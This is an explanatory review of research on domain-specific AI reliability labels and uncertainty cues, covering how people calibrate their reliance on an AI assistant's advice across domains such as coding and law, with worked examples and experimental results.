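# Domain-specific disclosure of AI capabilities and its effect on reliance on AI advice

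## What is domain-specific capability disclosure, and how is its success measured?

Capability disclosure means telling users how well an AI system performs. It is domain-specific when the information differs by subject or kind of task. Domain-specific disclosure matters most for general-purpose assistants that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and can reply to requests on almost any subject.

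Suppose a person asks an AI assistant for a short program that sorts the dates in a spreadsheet, then asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The assistant gets 95 of every 100 such coding requests right, but only 60 of every 100 such legal questions. Both replies are equally fluent and confident, so she can't tell from the prose that the legal answer is less likely to be right.

Mistakes in law or programming can have serious consequences. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent case citations from an LLM, and warn that developers who do not check generated code may ship major security holes. They argue that the breadth of LLMs can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides their limits in particular domains.

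Designers can try to make those limits visible in several ways. A *reliability label* states the system's accuracy or grade for one domain or kind of task, for instance "right on 60% of legal questions in tests". An *uncertainty expression* applies to a single answer and can be a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", a percentage, or a coloured mark on the doubtful words. Designers can also show a warning when a question falls outside the system's *tested competence*, meaning the domains and kinds of question on which someone has checked the system against known right answers and found it adequate. Researchers call a question *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike those on which the system was trained or tested. A *disclaimer*, by contrast, is a fixed notice that the system can be wrong. It reads the same under the sorting program and the advice about the deposit, so it doesn't help users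 tell the two apart.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) starts from two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

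Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may fully trust a system but have no time to switch it on. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe the opposite case, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

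Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is a poor substitute for observing how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the system's recommendations (r = .425), so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

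The terms for good and bad reliance also refer to behaviour. *Overreliance* is accepting the system's answer when it is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting the system's answer when it is right and one's own is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following the system when it is right and oneself when it is wrong. A measure against overreliance can easily cause *blanket distrust*, where people also rely less on the system's correct answers, or rely on it less in domains where it is reliable.

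### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Attitudes still matter, because they guide behaviour even if they do not settle it. Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust; trust that falls short of it is distrust. (For stated confidence the word has a parallel sense: a system is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time.)

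*Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. With poor resolution, a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust. Someone might know that the assistant is better at code than at law but still trust it at 80% for code and 75% for law.

*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part or aspect of the system. Lee and See divide it into functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity means a person trusts each function or mode according to its own capability. Temporal specificity means trust changes as capability changes from moment to moment, including when a new situation causes the change.

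Specificity is the property that matters for a general-purpose assistant, because no single level of trust fits domains in which its accuracy differs. If the woman with the spreadsheet asks equal numbers of coding and legal questions, and the assistant is right on 95% of the coding questions and 60% of the legal ones, it is right 77.5% of the time overall. If she trusts it at 77.5% for everything, her trust is calibrated overall but 17.5 points too low for code and 17.5 points too high for law. A disclaimer that lowered her trust to 60% would correct it for law but leave it 35 points too low for code.

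Lee and See had in mind machines with distinct modes, where an operator can at least learn which mode is on. A chat window has no separate modes for programming and law, so users have to distinguish the domains themselves, and their beliefs about accuracy in one task can carry over to the next (researchers call this carryover). A reliability label is an attempt to supply functional specificity from outside. Uncertainty expressions and out-of-competence warnings are meant to supply temporal specificity, since they vary with the question.

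### Measuring what people do with right and wrong answers

Schemmer and colleagues turned appropriate reliance into two numbers. In their procedure a person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can say there whom the person relied on. That leaves the questions on which exactly one of the two was right. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people who were wrong switch to right advice:

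$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person was wrong, the AI right, and the person switched}}{\text{all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people who were right resist wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person was right, the AI wrong, and the person held firm}}{\text{all cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

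Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both. The measures imply a narrower definition of overreliance than the usual one, because they exclude cases where someone who was already wrong accepts a wrong answer.

A small experiment in the same paper shows what this pair of measures can detect. About 200 people, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. People who had been wrong switched to right advice in 38.9% of cases with the highlighting, against 29.6% without. Resistance to wrong advice hardly changed (69.5% with highlighting against 71.9% without, a difference well within chance). Average trust on a seven-point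 scale was also similar, at 4.40 with the highlighting and 4.45 without, so the trust ratings alone would have suggested that the highlighting had no effect. The gain in switching is right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05), so I would not treat it as strong evidence for highlighting, but the experiment is still a useful demonstration that trust ratings and behaviour can diverge.

An overall agreement rate has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish selective caution from general distrust. If an assistant answers 60 of 100 legal questions correctly, two groups could each follow it on 50 of them. A selectively cautious group might accept 50 right answers and no wrong ones, while a merely distrustful group might accept 30 right and 20 wrong, as expected from tossing a coin. Both groups would have the same agreement rate, and both may well report the same trust in the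 assistant.

People with the same agreement rate can get very different results. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions. A person who follows it 7 times gets all 10 decisions right if they follow only its correct recommendations, but only 4 right if they follow all 3 wrong ones and reject 3 correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that final accuracy is misleading on its own, because it can rise just from people following the AI more.

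A recent experiment shows how a pooled score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants became no better at spotting errors, overriding wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without.

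Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure reliance only where the person's answer and the AI's differ, and they divide the resulting loss into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong questions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts Schemmer's measures to advice from LLMs, makes the same distinction and argues that the best interventions help users verify an answer.

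A reliability label such as "Right on 60% of legal questions" is the same for every legal answer. It can correct a false belief about how often the assistant is right, and so change how often people follow it, but it doesn't indicate which 40% of the answers are wrong. A label can therefore make people selective about which answers they follow within a domain only indirectly, by prompting them to check. An uncertainty expression differs from answer to answer, so it could, in principle, indicate directly which answers are more likely to be wrong.

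Researchers measure appropriate reliance in different ways. In their April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured it by what people did. Ten of them used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the rate of agreement with the AI, and eight the rate at which people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis stress that agreement rates, switching rates and trust ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate. Thirteen studies measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. This imbalance matters for disclosure because a disclosure that made people distrust all AI advice would count as a success in a study that measured only how often they accepted wrong answers.

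Even the better measures have two limits. Schemmer's procedure requires a first answer from the user, and Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such step and that people may cling to their first guess. The woman with the deposit probably had no answer before she asked. In such cases, researchers can still report separately how many right answers and how many wrong answers people accept. The second limit is harder to work around. All these measures need an answer key, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that life choices and ethical judgments often have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

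### A worked example with 100 legal questions

Suppose the assistant answers 100 legal questions and gets 60 right. Without a label, users follow 90% of its answers. They cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so they follow both at the same rate, accepting 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones. The designer then adds a label giving the true accuracy of 60%, though it is a large assumption that anyone can establish this figure. Users now follow 50% of the answers, again at the same rate for right and wrong ones, so they accept 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

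Users now accept 44% fewer wrong answers (down from 36 to 20) and 44% fewer right ones (down from 54 to 30). The drop in accepted wrong answers would look excellent in a study of overreliance.

Whether users are better off depends on how well they do on the questions they now answer themselves. A layperson who is right 40% of the time alone had 58 correct answers before the label, 54 from the assistant and 4 from the 10 questions she answered herself. After the label she has 50, 30 from the assistant and 20 of her own, a loss of 8. A user who is right 75% of the time alone goes from 61.5 correct answers to 67.5, a gain of 6. The last column of the table adds a more selective response, in which people accept just as few wrong answers but still accept the right ones.

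| Out of 100 legal questions | No label | Label, equal caution | Label, selective caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 30 | 54 |
| Total correct, user alone right 40% | 58 | 50 | 64.4 |
| Total correct, user alone right 75% | 61.5 | 67.5 | 73.5 |

The general form is short. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *h* for the user's own and *f* for the share of answers followed. If users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the share of correct results is

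$$f a + (1 - f) h = h + f (a - h)$$

Following the AI more often helps when *a* is larger than *h* and hurts when it is smaller, so the rule is to follow the AI only where it is more accurate than oneself. Schemmer and colleagues state the same rule for errors that nobody can detect case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as their baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following oneself. In the example, the baseline is 60 for the layperson and 75 for the expert. The layperson beats her baseline only with selective caution. The expert falls short of hers in every column and would do best to ignore the assistant on legal questions.

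The rule applies to a policy rather than a single outcome. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu suggest that this approach may suit generative AI better. They quote a case in which a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer, and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is surely appropriate, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

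The example also assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, so the layperson is right on 40% of the questions the assistant gets wrong, just as she is on the rest. She could therefore correct 16 of its 40 wrong answers. Real errors may well overlap, since a hard point of tenancy law is hard for everyone. If she knew the answer to only 4 of those 40 questions, a label could help her correct at most 4 answers, however carefully she used it. Her totals under equal caution would stay the same, because she would be right more often on the questions the assistant gets right. Results could also be better than in the table if people set the assistant aside mainly on the questions they know well.

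"One's own accuracy" should also be read broadly. If someone stops following the assistant, *h* is the accuracy of whatever they use instead, such as a guess or a lawyer's advice. The same label can therefore harm one user and help another, even when the figure on it is exactly right.

### Three results that a successful measure must show

To show that a label, an uncertainty expression or a warning works as domain-specific disclosure, an experiment must establish three things together.

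1. Users accept fewer wrong answers in the weak domain. The label in the example manages this, with a fall from 36 to 20.
2. Users go on accepting right answers in that domain. Here the label fails, with a fall from 54 to 30. The expert's total rose all the same, but only because she used the assistant less, and she could have had a bigger gain by not using it at all.
3. Reliance in the strong domains does not suffer. An experiment with legal questions alone cannot test this. It takes at least one domain in which the system is reliable, such as the coding requests, and a comparison of how often people follow the answers there with and without the measure.

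## Do people judge an AI assistant separately in each domain?

Experiments suggest that people only partly judge an AI assistant separately in each domain. They learn from its errors, but slowly, and its record in one domain affects what they expect of it in another. If they kept a separate record for each domain, they could in principle do without disclosure. The woman with the spreadsheet would see that the assistant's code ran, find out that its advice about the deposit was wrong, and then trust it differently for each kind of question.

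### Beliefs carry over to the next task

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) test this most directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 American adults a simulated assistant scripted to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. Each participant did ten questions of each kind, for 7,200 trials in all, and each task came first, second and third equally often. On every question, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw the assistant's answer next to the correct one and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right.

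At the start of each new task, before seeing the assistant attempt it, participants estimated how often it would be right. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next, according to the main statistical model, and 4.3 points higher according to a simpler one. If participants had judged each domain separately, their starting beliefs would not have depended on the previous task. For example, suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the assistant is right 90% of the time, and another finishes the grammar questions believing it is right 40% of the time. If both then move on to travel planning, the main model predicts that the first person's starting belief will be 15 points higher, even though both will use the same travel planner.

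Biswas and colleagues treat zero carryover as the rational standard, which assumes that skill at one task is no evidence of skill at another.

The estimate of 3 to 4 points may overstate how much one task influences the next, because some of the association could come from stable differences between people. Participants who trusted automation more in general had higher starting beliefs, by 8.4 points for each step on a five-point trust scale. They would tend to give high estimates at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if nothing carried over. The main model partly accounts for such differences, which is probably why its estimate is lower, but it has only two transitions per person.

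The order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. The assistant's actual accuracy in one task predicted participants' starting belief in the next when the statistical model left out their stated beliefs, but it added no measurable predictive power once those beliefs were included. So the assistant's earlier record seems to affect later expectations through the impression people take away from it.

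The design can't show whether carryover is the same between any two domains, because the assistant was always 90% accurate on pictures and 30% accurate on grammar. The grammar record was also below the 50% expected from guessing whether a sentence is correct or incorrect, and an assistant that does worse than chance may leave an unusually strong impression.

Participants' changes in belief between tasks don't show whether they adjusted for the domain. Compared with when they moved to grammar, they revised their beliefs upward by 7.4 points when they moved to travel planning and by 9.0 points when they moved to the picture questions. But participants starting the picture questions had just left a task with an accuracy of 30% or 60%, while those starting grammar had just left one with 60% or 90%. People who knew nothing about the domains would therefore produce the same pattern if they drifted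 back towards the same starting belief each time.

Beliefs also predicted reliance. At a given level of self-confidence, a belief 10 points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting the assistant answer. In the travel example, the 15-point gap would give the person with the higher belief about a 57% chance of delegating, compared with 50% for the other person. This is a rough calculation from a correlation, but it suggests that carryover from one task has a real but fairly modest effect on what people do next.

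### People learn from errors at about half the expected rate

Carryover would matter less if people quickly corrected their beliefs in the new domain. Biswas and colleagues compared the speed of correction with the Beta-Binomial model, a standard model of rational learning that treats a belief as a tally of imagined past observations. If a person thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of 10 observations, she reasons as though she had seen 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones. After one real error, her tally is 7 right out of 11, so her belief should fall to 63.6%, a drop of 6.4 points.

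In general, the belief should change after each answer by

$$\Delta b = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where *f* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the belief before the answer, *n*₀ is the weight of the original belief and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. In the example this is (0 − 0.7)/(10 + 1), or −0.064. A right answer would raise the belief by only 2.7 points, because she already expected it.

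The weight *n*₀ differs from person to person. The researchers estimated it by asking participants, before each task, what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The woman in the example would reply 72.7% and 63.6%. Someone with a larger *n*₀ would give two figures closer together.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average by only 52% of the predicted amount. At that rate, one error lowers the belief in the example by about 3.3 percentage points instead of 6.4, to 66.7%.

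Slow updating can leave a person's estimate inaccurate even after a whole task. Suppose the same person watches the assistant get 3 of 10 grammar questions right. A perfect Bayesian with her starting belief would end at 50% (10 right answers out of 20, counting real and imagined ones). If she updates about half as fast, she ends near 60%, twice the assistant's actual accuracy, and carries part of that inflated estimate into the next task.

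The estimate of "half" may be somewhat too low, because the predicted steps depend on participants' answers to two hypothetical questions, and random error in those answers would pull the estimated rate towards zero. Many of the answers failed basic checks, for instance because a participant expected to think less of the assistant after a right answer. The strictest rule for excluding them left 3,430 belief changes to analyse. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 and gave rates between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers excluded.

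An experiment with real money supports the same conclusion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and earned 50 cents if it succeeded. They paid a randomly drawn price only if their bid was at least that high, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

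Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Based on the tool's record, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure (90% of 50) and 25 cents after five, so its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, and some may have disliked gambling, so their bids could reasonably differ from these values. Still, the small drop is what we would expect if people learn slowly from errors.

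Participants in both experiments saw every outcome. A programmer may get similar feedback when she runs the code, but a tenant who asks about a deposit may not learn whether the answer was right for months, if ever. Without feedback to correct it, her initial belief about the assistant stays the same, including anything she carried over from other domains.

### Errors at one task change reliance on another

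Carryover can also make people reject good advice. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested choice independence, a principle from decision theory. Under this principle, a person who would hand task A to an AI that is good at both A and B should also hand it task A when it is good at A but bad at B, if the tasks are unrelated.

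The 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two invented crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. They were told to focus on wind and ignore temperature for the easy crop, but had to work out the rule for the hard crop themselves. They first studied a table of 20 past rounds, which listed the AI's errors on each crop, and then made 10 practice predictions with feedback. In the 10 rounds that counted for money, they made their own predictions and then decided for each crop whether to submit the AI's prediction instead, without seeing it. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, while for others it had a large built-in error on one of them.

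The experiment also varied whether random changes in the crops' water needs were small and constant or large and rare. The table gives the share of predictions that participants delegated to the AI for a crop on which the AI performed as well as possible.

| Crop and type of chance variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small and constant | 46% | 35% |
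| Easy crop, large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, large and rare | 71% | 82% |

In both versions, the AI's errors elsewhere reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 percentage points. Participants would nearly always have done better to delegate this crop, because the AI missed its needs by about 3 units or less on average, while participants missed by 8 or 9. The fall is therefore underreliance in a strong domain, which domain-specific disclosure ought to prevent. Its exact size is uncertain because each comparison had only about 100 people per group and a p-value just under 0.04, but the fall appeared twice.

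The hard crop gave a different result. In one version, the difference in delegation was small enough to be chance (78% against 73%). In the other, participants delegated more when the AI was bad at the easy crop (82% against 71%), which Erlei and colleagues call surprising. These participants were also more confident in the AI's predictions for the hard crop, even though they rated the overall system as less reliable. This may be because a good record looks better beside a bad one. Participants saw the two records side by side, whereas those in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the three tasks one after another and had less opportunity to compare.

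In the version with large, rare variation, participants' estimates of the AI's advantage on the easy crop did not differ measurably with its performance on the hard crop, but they still delegated less when it was bad at the hard crop. Even if disclosure gives people accurate beliefs about one domain, errors in another may therefore still affect reliance.

The two tasks were very similar, which probably made spillover more likely. Both were about how much water a crop needs, so a participant could reasonably have formed a single view of the AI's skill at irrigation. Programming and tenancy law have less in common, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary how similar the tasks are.

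### What people infer from a single answer, a simple mistake or a list of functions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use an LLM's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another, at a time when GPT-4 was among the most capable models. They asked people how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, with subjects ranging from mathematics and law to literature. In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. The researchers then favoured pairs that were more likely to do so, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

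That can be consistent with the carryover between grammar, travel and pictures because the amounts of evidence are very different. In the example above, one error lowers a person's belief by 3.3 points within the same task. With a carryover of 0.3, belief about the next task falls by only about 1 point, a change few people would bother to report. Ten answers with feedback can add up to a difference that people notice. Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues could also read both questions and see that, say, a physics problem had little to do with Japanese literature.

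Vafa and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happens when such inferences are wrong. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. A user who correctly sees the first model as an arithmetic tool will get only right answers from it. The second model is more capable, but a user who concludes that it is good at all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, will get wrong answers to a third of them.

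In these tests, the more capable models of the time could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them when mistakes had serious consequences, because people became overconfident after brief interactions. Newer models have since replaced those, but the argument applies to any system whose strengths don't follow the order people expect.

Researchers call an AI tool's uneven pattern of strengths a *jagged frontier*. Anthis and colleagues expected this unevenness to discourage people from using the tool, and tested this by placing its failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. An error on a simple task should be more surprising and make the tool seem less predictable. Participants who saw it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p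 = 0.161).

This result could mean that people count errors without much regard to where they occur. It is equally compatible with people judging the tool differently for simple and complex diagrams, because the comparison uses average bids. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving her average unchanged. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams separately within each group.

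Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly users can see what a tool is good at, and that the tool needn't resemble a person for them to see this. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues feared that an assistant's range of functions might itself create an illusion of universal competence. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 participants a Reddit post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. Some saw a panel that offered only a summary, while others saw one that also offered topic tags and a fact-check. People who saw all three functions rated the assistant as more versatile (a standardised effect of 0.40). The effects on its perceived intelligence (0.13) and on trust in its ability (0.11) were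 much smaller, and neither was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

A list of functions therefore seems to influence people's judgments less than a record of right and wrong answers. But the evidence against an illusion of competence is weak, because participants saw the assistant only briefly, all three functions dealt with the same post, and the study measured attitudes rather than reliance. Someone who has used an assistant daily for a year, for work and for private matters, has seen far more of its range than a three-box panel can show.

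### What an undisclosed weakness can cost

In most of these experiments, participants could see the assistant fail. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments without such feedback, in a domain where the assistant was weak. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could ask an AI assistant, and everyone could decline to answer. The assistant was Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong. Several leading models did much better on most of the six questions.

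Access to the assistant made people much less accurate and much more confident. When no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it. The share of questions on which people withheld an answer fell from 44% to 3% in one experiment and from 36% to 6% in another. The assistant must have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given, since people answered more questions with it but got fewer right.

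Financial incentives made people a little more careful. The table shows one of the experiments, in which some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Participants in the AI groups chose whether to ask for advice. Subtracting the other two columns from 100 gives the share of wrong answers.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
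| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

With money at stake, participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when there was none. They still lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without AI. Someone who wrote "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results, and the pattern was similar.

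The experiments covered only one domain, so they can't establish whether this behaviour is carryover, with people assuming that an assistant that is good at so much else must know about films too. Having an answer readily available could be enough to explain the behaviour, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

They also can't show how well people tell right advice from wrong, because nearly all the advice was wrong. A separate experiment on what its researchers call "cognitive surrender" gives some idea. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, its 359 participants followed ChatGPT's advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% when it was wrong. People were only slightly selective.

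Marcoccia and colleagues did not tell participants in any condition that the assistant was weak on film details, and participants never learned which model they were using. The researchers leave to future work whether teaching people how and when LLMs fail would make them readier to say "I don't know". Biswas and colleagues recommend reliability indicators for each domain but did not test any. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore measures the damage a hidden weakness can do in a domain picked for that weakness, but it does not show how much of that damage a warning would have prevented.

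## Do reliability figures for each kind of task lead people to rely on the right answers?

Accuracy figures lead people away from weak AI systems, but there is much less evidence that a figure for each kind of task helps people replace a system's wrong answers with right ones. *Misplaced Trust* (2020), a study of how people with different levels of mathematical knowledge trust machine-learning recommendations, noted that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether information about a model's performance is useful to users and, if so, to which ones.

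### One accuracy figure for the whole system

The simplest disclosure is a single figure, such as "right 80% of the time in tests". Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran large randomised experiments in which laypeople were told a model's accuracy on test data and then saw how well it did in practice (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2019). They measured trust by asking people how much they trusted the model and by counting how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy.

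Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of showing people a reliability figure when the AI is worse than they expect. The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television game in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them may lie. Participants guessed who was the real person in each of five transcripts. They then saw an AI's pick for each transcript and could keep their own or switch, with $3 at stake on one randomly drawn transcript.

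The researchers had already run a GPT-4-based system on 132 transcripts. They put together sets of five transcripts on which it was right once, twice or three times, creating advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Half the participants learned their adviser's accuracy rate before deciding whether to switch. In the table, a switch means that a participant chose a different answer from the AI and then adopted the AI's, and every percentage is a share of all transcripts.

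| AI right on | Own first picks right | Switched, figure hidden | Switched, figure shown | Final picks right, figure hidden | Final picks right, figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Without a reliability figure, participants switched to the adviser's answer about equally often, however accurate the adviser was. When they saw a figure, they switched less often if the adviser was right 20% or 40% of the time, and about as often as without the figure if it was right 60% of the time.

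Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Write *p*ᵢ for the accuracy a person expects of her own pick, *p*ₑ for the accuracy she expects of the AI and *p*ₐ for the AI's actual accuracy. Without a figure she switches when *p*ₑ is greater than *p*ᵢ, and with one she switches when *p*ₐ is greater than *p*ᵢ. A truthful figure therefore reverses her choice only if *p*ᵢ lies between *p*ₑ and *p*ₐ. Participants who had seen no figure typically thought the AI had got three of the five transcripts right, whichever adviser they had. A figure of 60% matched this estimate, while 20% and 40% were well below it.

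The model also shows that an accuracy figure for the AI can't correct people's overconfidence in their own answers. Participants' average confidence in their own picks was about 60%, but those with the best adviser had been right only 37% of the time. If they had known this, they would have switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement and ended with 60% right. Those who saw the AI's true accuracy ended with 46%, because they still overestimated their own accuracy and so relied on the AI too little.

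Whether disclosure helped people get more answers right is less clear. With the 20% adviser, final accuracy was almost the same with the figure (25%) as without it (26%). Bhattacharya and colleagues find a benefit by comparing final picks with first ones. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points when the figure was hidden and stayed level when it was shown. But the informed group started lower, with about 25% of first picks right against 31%, before either group knew that there was an AI. That difference could easily be chance, but it left the informed group's accuracy less room to fall. The gain was clearest with the 40% adviser, where informed participants ended 6 points higher than uninformed ones, though neither group ended measurably above or below its own first picks.

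When participants knew that an adviser was worse than guessing, they still switched to its answer in 14% of transcripts. The experiment favored labels, because the figure described the same five transcripts that participants were given, while a real label can only report how a system did on other questions.

### Accuracy figures in a choice among ten systems

In the game-show experiment, people who rejected a weak adviser could only guess for themselves. A reliability figure may be more useful when people have a better option to turn to. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people, who each made ten decisions about whether a skin spot was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned at once whether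 the answer was right, and earned a small bonus if it was.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. (This is the figure in the payoff calculations, though one passage of the paper reverses it.) Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers replaced all ten after each decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

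Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy figure for each system, either about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the high figure, but so did a third of the bad ones. These bad systems imitate a system that does well on a benchmark but badly in real use. A smaller group of 30 people also saw a rating of each system's training data, which exposed all the bad systems.

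A system with a high figure was therefore less likely to be right when bad systems were more common. When three of the ten systems were bad, eight had the high figure and seven of those were good, so a system with the high figure was right about 81% of the time (7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 15%). The table gives the same calculation for each group. Its last column gives the difference in right answers between people who saw the accuracy figures and people who saw only names, calculated from the difference in their earnings.

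| Bad systems out of ten | Real accuracy of a system picked at random | Real accuracy of a system with the high figure | Extra right answers per ten decisions from seeing the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Seeing the figures did not measurably change how often participants delegated. The gains came from choosing bad systems less often. Ideally, reliability labels on a general assistant would have the same effect, so the woman with the spreadsheet would keep using the assistant for code but take the question about her deposit elsewhere.

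When nine of the ten systems were bad, this kind of redirection was no longer enough. Even a system with the high figure was right only 34% of the time, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Participants should have stopped delegating, but they still handed over about a third of their decisions, whether or not they saw the figures.

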